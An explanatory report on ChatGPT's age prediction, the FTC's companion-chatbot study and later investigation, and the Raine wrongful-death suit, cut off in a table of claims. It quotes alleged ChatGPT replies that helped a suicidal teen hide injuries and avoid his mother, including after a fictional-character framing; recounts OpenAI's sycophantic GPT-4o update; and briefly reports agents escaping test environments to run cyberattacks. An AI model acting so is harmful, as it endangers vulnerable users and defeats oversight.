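# The FTC inquiry and the wrongful-death lawsuits behind ChatGPT's age prediction

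## What OpenAI announced in January 2026, and the pressures reported with it

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, a method it calls age prediction. It bases the estimates on account data and how people use their accounts. ChatGPT automatically restricts some content on accounts that appear to belong to minors. News reports on the announcement also described pressure on the company from a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, and from lawsuits by families who say that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death.

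According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the restrictions apply to graphic violence, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Teenagers who said they were under 18 when they signed up already had extra safeguards. With age prediction, OpenAI stopped relying only on the age users gave. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification service. The rollout covered ChatGPT's consumer plans, and OpenAI said the European Union would follow within weeks.

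### How news reports made the link

CNBC gave the fullest account, reporting that OpenAI and other technology companies were "facing a probe from the FTC" over possible harm to children and teenagers, and that OpenAI was a defendant in "several wrongful death lawsuits", one of them over a teenage boy's suicide. eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Age Detection System Includes 'Selfie' Verification* also reported both pressures but credited CNBC for the lawsuit, so it adds little independent support. Techstrong.ai's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* mentioned both as well, and reported a further purpose for the new system, which was to keep minors out of a less restricted "adult mode" that OpenAI wanted to offer adults.

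Other outlets mentioned the deaths or the lawsuits and gave less space to the regulator, or none. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* mentioned a wrongful-death suit. TechCrunch's *In an effort to protect young users* (Ropek, 2026) mentioned heavy criticism of OpenAI and several teenage suicides reportedly linked to the chatbot. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for teens* (2026), on the site Creative Collaboration, described suits by parents who allege that ChatGPT coached their children towards suicide or failed to respond properly to their distress, and noted that OpenAI had denied the allegations in the first of these suits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) added a single line about seven "psychological harm" lawsuits from 2025.

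Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) explained the rollout as preparation for allowing adult content, which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, expected in the first quarter of 2026. It did not mention the FTC or the lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* gave the same explanation and also mentioned teenagers who had become dangerously dependent on chatbots, in some cases fatally.

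OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the FTC nor the lawsuits. Coverage links them to the announcement by timing, which is suggestive. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Three weeks later, on 16 September, the company made public its plan for an age-prediction system, according to *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. At the time, 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* presented the plan as following a wave of stories and lawsuits about teenage suicides. OpenAI's own explanation, in *Building towards age prediction*, was that ChatGPT should not answer a 15-year-old the way it answers an adult.

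Nine days after the rollout, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults over 18 and had introduced age prediction to support this. This direct statement of the adult-content motive is better evidence of purpose than a sequence of dates. The motive is compatible with legal pressure, though, because planning to loosen rules for adults and being sued by families over teenagers both give a company reason to tell the two groups apart.

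### ChatGPT and its younger users

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to users in ordinary language. People use it for homework, coding and office work, as well as conversation and personal advice. It had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 800 million by January 2026, according to Reuters.

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* says that users between 13 and 18 need a parent's consent and warns that the chatbot may produce material unsuitable for some ages. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. It places users in this version if they state an age of 13 to 17 or if age prediction puts them under 18, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported.

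The number of teenagers using ChatGPT is harder to establish because available surveys tend to ask about chatbots in general. Axios cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, in which nearly three-quarters of US teenagers said they used AI for companionship. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, gives a figure closer to the subject of the lawsuits. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That age range includes young adults, whom even perfect age prediction would leave in the adult version.

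### GPT-4o

ChatGPT's replies come from a language model, a piece of trained software that OpenAI replaces or adjusts several times a year. The same user may therefore be using a rather different system a few months later. Most of the early lawsuits concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released on 13 May 2024.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) promised "much more natural human-computer interaction". A single model handled text, images and sound, and could answer speech in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation. OpenAI made it available to both free users and subscribers. Before release, the company rated the model's risks in four areas, which did not include emotional dependence, and found none above "medium". The four were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own.

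That omission became relevant on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

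In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the update's sycophancy to how it had trained the model. During training, the company scores a model's sample replies and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

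OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because users had reacted well. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI did test its models' answers on topics such as suicide, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

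The admission concerns only an update that was in use for less than a week, whereas GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT, with one interruption, for 21 months. Families whose complaints concern other periods cannot rely on it to describe the version their relative used. But it does show that by May 2025 OpenAI knew that an agreeable model could endanger some users and that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

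OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched a successor, GPT-5. It brought the model back after some paying users objected that they wanted more time to move their work and liked the older model's conversational style and warmth. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It did not mention the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model was retired on that date. Business and education customers kept it inside their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, and outside developers could still use it in their own products.

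### Studies, investigations, lawsuits and findings

Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* calls the FTC the main consumer protection watchdog in the United States. Among other things, the agency enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2026, CNBC used the word "probe", which can refer to two different FTC activities.

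The FTC inquiry into chatbots and young people that reporters had in mind in January was a study, meant to help the agency understand an industry. For such studies, the FTC uses Section 6(b) orders, which require companies to answer questions about their business in a written report. It does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

The other is an investigation, in which the FTC looks into possible violations of law. It usually uses a civil investigative demand, the agency's equivalent of a subpoena, and may end with no action, a settlement, or a case against the company. In summer 2026 the FTC also opened an investigation of OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other AI companies, which it confirmed on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had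 subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. This investigation cannot have been among the pressures behind the age-prediction rollout, because it began months afterward.

Private people and states can sue without waiting for a regulator. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of eight states sued OpenAI separately, four months after Florida did. Their main allegation, as summarized in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*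 (2026).

A defendant is found liable only when a judge or jury decides that it is legally responsible. In a civil case, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. In a settlement, the parties agree to end the case without a finding of liability, and the defendant often admits nothing.

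### Complaints, wrongful-death claims and survival actions

Most of what the public knows about the families' cases comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff (the person who sues) describes what happened, lists the legal claims and asks for a remedy, usually money or a court order. The plaintiff's lawyers write this unproven account before they have seen most of the defendant's internal documents, and they select the facts and the passages of conversation that help their client.

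The defendant can immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would give the plaintiff a claim. If the family wins this ruling, its case can go forward, but it has not yet proved any of the facts. The two sides test the evidence later, when they exchange documents, question witnesses under oath and, if they do not settle, go to trial.

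Relatives bring a wrongful-death claim for their own losses when someone's wrongful act causes a death. In California, where many of the private suits against OpenAI are pending, those losses include the dead person's financial support and companionship. Parents can bring the claim if their child left no spouse, partner or children. In a survival action, the estate pursues the claim that the dead person could have brought, had they lived, for harm they suffered before death. California courts can award punitive damages in a survival action but generally not on a wrongful-death claim. The same parents often bring both, as relatives and as representatives of the estate.

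Some people have also sued OpenAI over their own injuries. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced a group of suits in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and harmed the mental health of others.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI in San Francisco. |
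| 11 September 2025 | The FTC opens its study of companion chatbots and young people. |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is building an age-prediction system. |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT. |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT. |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens. |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI. |
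| 15 October 2026 | News outlets report FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. |

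## How the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots works

The FTC's inquiry began four months before CNBC and other outlets mentioned it in January 2026. On 10 September 2025 the FTC decided to study companies that offer "AI companions". The next day it announced orders requiring seven companies, including OpenAI, to answer questions in writing. The three commissioners in office, all Republicans, voted unanimously for the orders. The Commission's other two seats were vacant. President Trump had fired the two Democrats in March 2025, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

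### Why the Commission opened the study

The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* relies on media reports suggesting that some companies released companion chatbots without adequately checking for harm to children's safety and privacy. A chatbot might give a child instructions for violent or otherwise physically harmful acts, or engage a minor in obscene role play. Children might also confide sensitive information to a program designed to talk like a trusted friend, and companies could then sell or exploit that information. The resolution names no company and does not mention suicide. It authorises "any and all compulsory process available", meaning every legal power the agency has to demand information.

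The FTC's authority for the study comes from Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency describes as a power to conduct studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". The agency has also called the study an investigation. The resolution includes the heading "Nature and Scope of Investigation", and Chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke of "the 6(b) investigation" in an interview with MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Reporters who wrote "probe" were close to the FTC's usage, even though the agency was not accusing anyone.

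Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement that protecting children online was a top priority, "and so is fostering innovation in critical sectors of our economy". In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak wrote that she had been concerned by reports of alarming conversations with young users and reports that employees had warned their companies about weak protections. She had encouraged the Commission to carry out such a study, and cited her speeches from April and June 2025.

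Mark Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, began with the death of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI 16 days earlier. He relied on the parents' complaint and a newspaper article and presented ChatGPT's part in the death as alleged, so his statement adds no independent evidence. It shows that at least one commissioner had the lawsuit in mind when he voted, but the suit cannot have been the study's only origin, because Holyoak's speeches came before it. Meador called chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must comply with consumer protection law, but he was not ruling on whether a court should treat them as products in a liability case.

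### Who received the orders, and how long they had

The FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order, possibly because the FTC told recipients not to seek information from legally separate subsidiaries.

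People use ChatGPT mainly as a general assistant, but the study's definition of a companion is wide enough to include it. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the sample text of the orders, defines a companion product as any program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication". The FTC's examples include emotional support, educational or professional advice, and entertainment, so marketing a chatbot as a work tool does not exempt it.

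The procedure began with a letter from April Tabor (2025), the Commission's secretary, asking each company to arrange a call with staff by 25 September to discuss timing and format. Within 14 days of receiving the order, a company had to tell the FTC whether it held all the information requested and, if not, who did. Within 45 days, or by late October, it had to file a "special report" answering 23 numbered requests, and an official had to swear to its contents. Most requests cover the period from 1 January 2022 until the company has fully complied. Some, including the main request on age restrictions, are not limited to a particular period.

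In its order, the FTC invited companies to negotiate narrower requests, so the 45-day deadline was a starting point. By mid-November 2025, Ferguson said the first responses were just coming in, according to MLex's *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*. In June 2026, he told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. This suggests the FTC was still collecting answers about eight months after the original deadline.

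### What the FTC asked

The order covers how each company makes money from its chatbot and whether it has linked earnings to engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product. Companies must report revenue each month by source and by age group. They must also describe features that make chats longer or more frequent, and produce the plans behind them, including presentations to investors. For daily sessions and minutes, the FTC requested the median, the 75th percentile and the 95th percentile, which only the heaviest 5% of users exceed. These figures can show very heavy use that an average would hide.

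The FTC's requests about characters apply more to Character.AI than to ChatGPT. Companies must list the 100 most popular characters in every age group for each year. They must also explain how they review and approve new characters, including user-created ones, and provide the standing instructions that shape the most popular ones. The FTC also asks how companies decided whether to allow sexual conversations, and how those decisions affected the amount of sexual material that minors received. This request is relevant to OpenAI, which planned an "adult mode".

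The order includes detailed questions about how each company tested for "negative impacts" before releasing a product and before each update that materially changed it. The FTC defines a negative impact as any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a chatbot's replies, its design or people's use of it, including excessive use. The definition is broad enough to include encouragement of self-harm or emotional dependence, although the order mentions suicide only once, as an example of a subject on which a chatbot might refer users to outside help. A company must state which harms it looked for, what threshold a version had to meet, which safeguards it considered and why it rejected any of them. It must also give the job title of whoever approved the release.

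OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o falls within the period the inquiry covers and seems to be the kind of change the FTC meant. OpenAI has published an account of how its checks missed the problem with the update. A full answer to the FTC would also include who approved the update and which safeguards OpenAI considered and rejected.

Other requests cover the period after release. Companies must explain how they monitor for harm, how many complaints they receive on each topic, and what they changed in response. They must also produce documents about concerns their employees raised, which matches one of Holyoak's reasons for wanting the study. The request for individual incidents covers replies that the company has linked to a negative impact or to one of its most common complaint topics, and messages in which a user broke its rules. A company could therefore leave a harmful reply out of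 its response to this request if it had never linked the reply to either and the user had broken no rule.

The FTC also asked what companies tell users, parents and app stores about a chatbot's abilities and limits, its risks and its intended audience, including any information they gave app stores to help set an age rating. For parental controls and similar settings, companies must state whether each was on by default and how many people in each age group turned it on. These answers would let the agency compare a company's public statements with its internal research.

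The last large group of requests covers the personal data companies collect from conversations, including why they collect it, how long they keep it, who can see it and whether they sell it. Companies must list the tools for deleting data and say whether parents can use them. They must also describe the conclusions they draw from users' conversations, which would include an estimate of a user's age based on what the user typed. The FTC also said it was interested in how companies comply with the rule under COPPA, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13.

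### The questions about age

Throughout the order, the FTC divides users into children (under 13), teens (13 to 17), young adults (18 to 24) and people 25 or over, plus any other age bands a company uses for users under 25. It asks for most figures on use and revenue by group. Measures that apply only to users under 18 do not cover the young adults.

Request 16, the main one on age in the FTC's order, requires each company to describe every method of checking or estimating age that it uses or has considered using, along with its research and "the reasons why You rejected particular techniques or technologies". A company that had decided against age checks because they were costly, inaccurate or unpopular would have to say so. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction five days after the FTC announced the orders. Whatever prompted the plan, it is the sort of method OpenAI would have to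 describe.

In Request 16, the FTC also asks how companies enforce their age rules when a user's message reveals or suggests that they are under 18, and which protections then take effect. If a user signed up as an adult and later typed that they were 15, a complete answer would explain whether the company had any way of noticing and, if so, what it changed. Another request, for internal figures on how minors use the product, mentions "linguistic indicators, or behavioral signals" that lead a company to review an account or intervene.

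The accuracy of the companies' answers depends on how much they know about their users. Before age prediction, OpenAI relied on the ages that people gave. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would appear in its early figures as a young adult, unless the company had other evidence. The FTC encountered a similar problem in an earlier study of social media and video services. Several companies reported that they inferred users' ages, but Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, pointed out in a statement on the results that some did so only for ages above 13, and commented that "if you never look, you'll never find it". Those companies could supposedly recognise a user of 13 or 14 but not a younger one.

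Although the order probes age checks closely, it does not require any company to introduce them.

### What a study can and cannot do

Companies that receive the order must respond, and they can face penalties under federal law for failing to file a report or filing a false one. These penalties cover only reporting, so if a company truthfully described releasing a chatbot with poor safeguards, the FTC would need a separate legal proceeding to fine it, make it change the product or make it compensate anyone.

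Much of what the companies disclose may also never become public. The FTC promises to report confidential commercial or financial information only in combined or anonymous form. It must generally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission the company has marked confidential. The FTC may therefore publish a report on what "some companies" did without saying whether OpenAI was one of them, which would make the report less useful for learning what OpenAI knew about a particular risk.

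Both commissioners who wrote separately expected the study to inform later enforcement. Holyoak wrote that Section 6(b) lets the agency approach its policy and enforcement work "in an informed manner". Meador more explicitly described a second stage, in which the agency would investigate particular companies. If such investigations proved warranted and turned up violations, he wrote, the Commission should not hesitate to act.

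Ferguson told MLex in a June 2026 interview that the FTC should first understand how chatbots work, then what consumers expect of them, and only then bring cases on established legal grounds such as deception, unfairness and false advertising. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement", he said. The companies' answers would help the agency judge whether they had made false claims about their products.

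His record on AI fits that description. The FTC settled with Workado over allegedly false claims about a tool for detecting AI-written text, and finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". It also set aside a Biden-era order against Rytr, whose writing tool people had used to generate fake reviews. Ferguson had opposed that order at the time. An FTC case against a chatbot maker would therefore seem more likely to concern what the company said about safety than how it designed the chatbot.

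Even a successful FTC case might bring families no money. The FTC told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it can no longer use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain money for consumers over unfair or deceptive practices. The provision had been the agency's main route to refunds in fraud cases for decades, until the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it does not allow this. The private lawsuits seek money that the FTC is poorly placed to obtain for families.

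### How long the study may take

The FTC's earlier study of social media and video services suggests how long such an inquiry can take. In December 2020 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to nine companies: Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap, ByteDance, Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp. According to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Staff Report on Data Practices of Social Media*, the agency announced the staff report on 19 September 2024, three years and nine months later.

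The companies caused part of the difficulty. In the preface to the FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), Samuel Levine, who then headed the agency's consumer protection bureau, complained of "limited, incomplete, or unhelpful responses". When staff asked companies for a full list of the data they collected, the answers were often delayed and incomplete. Some companies could not identify all the data themselves. Levine wrote that the agency got enough information only because it could threaten to take the companies to court. Snap and companies from the Meta and Alphabet groups are recipients in both studies, so the FTC is again dealing with some of the businesses that Levine criticised collectively.

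In the 2024 report, FTC staff found that the companies generally treated teenagers like adult users and that very few gave parents any rights over a teenager's account. Staff warned that a given finding might not apply to every company. The report's recommendations did not bind the companies, and Levine addressed his conclusions to policymakers.

Ferguson wants the chatbot study to move faster than most 6(b) studies, which he told MLex usually take about five years. He expected to release this one "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said the FTC had chosen a small group of companies because it did not want to publish a report on an industry that had since changed. OpenAI has already changed ChatGPT, retiring GPT-4o from it in February 2026 and launching a separate version for teenagers in August. Even a report published early in 2027 would partly describe products that people no longer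 use.

Ferguson hopes the findings will help Congress and state legislatures, whose debates have drawn mostly on anecdotes and prominent incidents. Lawmakers have already begun to act without waiting for the findings. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed a bill to keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots, and by June at least seven states had enacted specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors.

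### Where the study stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the FTC appears not to have published a report or interim findings, or to have brought a case against any of the seven companies over what they disclosed in the study. Ferguson's June interview remains the latest detailed account of the study's progress. The lack of findings is not evidence for or against OpenAI, because the agency was not due to publish yet.

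By April 2026 the Commission had shrunk to two members, Ferguson and Meador, after Holyoak left for another federal post. At a Senate hearing that month, Ferguson said the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", Lima-Strong reported.

Character Technologies, one of the recipients of the FTC's orders, may be sold before the study ends. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 14 October, 40 state attorneys general, acting separately from the FTC's study, filed a notice in the proceedings calling for any sale to protect children and users' private conversations. An investigation by several states had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections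 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The investigation that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 is a separate proceeding. The agency is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies violated the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising reports by CBS News and ABC News. The investigation is based on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can open an investigation without showing either, but it would have to prove one of them to win a case on this basis.

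The background was a series of security incidents, many previously undisclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). According to CBS News, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and conducted cyberattacks. The 2025 study arose from a very different worry, that a chatbot's replies might harm the child reading them.

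On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, gave the fullest account, based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to compel senior executives to testify about their products. The FTC declined to tell CBS News more about the investigation. OpenAI responded, "We will engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

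None of these accounts describes minors as a subject of the investigation. Curi mentions children only in connection with the lawsuit that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on the same day. The demands are not public, however, and a request for marketing materials and safeguards could cover OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers. Nothing public indicates that the investigation grew out of the chatbot study, although OpenAI is a target of both.

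## Raine v. OpenAI: what the family alleges and what OpenAI answers

The FTC has not published what the companies told it, so the most detailed public account of how ChatGPT replied to a teenager in distress comes from a lawsuit. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died by suicide. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the Raines could not yet name. OpenAI reported that a California court later coordinated a number of ChatGPT cases about mental health into one proceeding.

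The Raines searched Adam's devices after his death and found his conversations with ChatGPT, which their lawyers quote at length. In its public statement on the case, OpenAI objects that the excerpts are selective but does not call them false, so the quoted messages are the best-supported part of the family's account. The lawyers' explanations of why ChatGPT produced its replies and how those replies affected Adam are inferences.

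### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

Adam was a 16-year-old high school student in California with three siblings. According to his parents' *Complaint* (2025), he started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He also asked about universities, becoming a doctor and California's rules for teenage drivers. From at least January 2025, he paid for a monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription.

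In late autumn Adam began writing to ChatGPT about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. The Raines object that it did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. In December Adam wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts.

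The Raines allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources. In one exchange they quote, ChatGPT first resisted and pointed him to help, but it also offered to assist if he was asking for a piece of writing. Soon afterward he wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered. Both sides later relied on exchanges like this one.

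Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April 2025. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, warned him that one attempt had put his life in danger and suggested medical attention, but it also advised him on hiding an injury. When he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT called it "wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Adam then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

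In Adam's last days, ChatGPT discussed his plans with him, told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint's opening summary dates this offer to five days before his death, but its detailed account dates it to the day before. On his final night, according to the quoted messages, ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents without waking them and answered technical questions about a photograph of his preparations. Adam died on 11 April.

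These excerpts directly support the allegation that ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager dangerous information and discouraged him from seeking his mother's help. The Raines also allege that the replies caused Adam's death. Messages alone cannot prove this, because it depends on what he would have done without ChatGPT.

### What the family says OpenAI's monitoring recorded

OpenAI has moderation software that estimates how likely a message or image is to contain self-harm, violence or sexual material. The Raines allege that it analysed everything Adam sent and that OpenAI "tracked" his crisis as it happened. Their complaint gives these totals for September 2024 to April 2025:

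| What the complaint counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |

The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details about a user for later conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

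It is unclear who produced the moderation figures. Fortune (2025), following the complaint's wording, reported that OpenAI's systems "found" the 377 messages. But the Raines sued before they could demand OpenAI's internal records. They cite scores from the Moderation API, a version of the software that outside developers can use, so their side may have run Adam's messages through it after he died. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not whether it did at the time.

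Other parts of the allegation are hypothetical. The lawyers write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs such as isolation and farewells, which implies that they do not know whether OpenAI ran one. They also report that Adam's last photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk. That score supports the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were weak, but it fits poorly with the claim that its systems tracked the crisis in real time.

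The 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include messages that tried to direct Adam to help, such as referrals to a suicide hotline, so the count does not measure how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide.

### The alleged design choices

The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for his growing dependence on ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to keep people talking, and they point to four features.

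OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's memory feature by default, and Adam left it on. The company said memory would make ChatGPT more helpful over time. The Raines allege that GPT-4o used it to build a psychological profile of Adam and create the illusion that it understood him better than any person could. They infer this purpose from the way ChatGPT replied.

The family also objects to GPT-4o's human-like manner. The model wrote in the first person, used phrases such as "I'm here for you" and was available at any hour. The Raines argue that teenagers are especially likely to mistake such language for real care. In one quoted message, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, but that ChatGPT had "seen it all" and was "still your friend".

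Third, the Raines allege that GPT-4o was too agreeable. They quote OpenAI's admission that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the sycophantic update, which it released two weeks after Adam's death, so the admission cannot apply to the version he used. The conversations themselves are better evidence for the family, because ChatGPT often affirmed what Adam wrote about wanting to die.

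Finally, ChatGPT did not automatically end conversations about suicide. The Raines argue that OpenAI had the means to do this, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, such as a whole book. Such a refusal shows that OpenAI could train the model to decline a request. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI already had a working way to end conversations, because a user can normally keep chatting after a refusal.

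Before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who mention suicide, because users find that jarring. ChatGPT was meant to keep talking while directing them to helplines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Both sides seem to agree that ChatGPT stayed in such conversations by design, but they disagree about whether OpenAI did this to support users or to hold their attention.

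### The alleged shortening of safety tests

According to the complaint, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. The Raines allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways a system can cause harm.

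The Raines rely on unnamed "reports" for the one-week figure. They also quote an OpenAI employee who said colleagues planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. They cite the departures of two leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, soon after the launch. Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

This material supports the claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but it is less directly connected to Adam's death. The team that described the tests as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-4o under that programme did not cover emotional dependence. With more time, the team might have tested more thoroughly for cyberattack and weapons risks without learning how the model would answer a suicidal teenager over several months.

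In August 2025 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's safety and performance. The Raines infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions, and report that GPT-4o scored 100% in such tests on refusing to give instructions for self-harm. The score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns, which are closer to how Adam used ChatGPT. The difference suggests that the single-question tests made GPT-4o look safer than it was. The Raines also allege that OpenAI knew this in May 2024 and hid it, but the difference in scores does not suggest that.

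They also allege that the rush left GPT-4o with conflicting rules. OpenAI instructed it to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. The family argues that this made it hard for the model to act on signs of danger that had built up over months.

### The seven claims

The Raines are suing as parents and on Adam's behalf. Their fifth claim is against the OpenAI companies only, and all their other claims are against every defendant.

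| Claim | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
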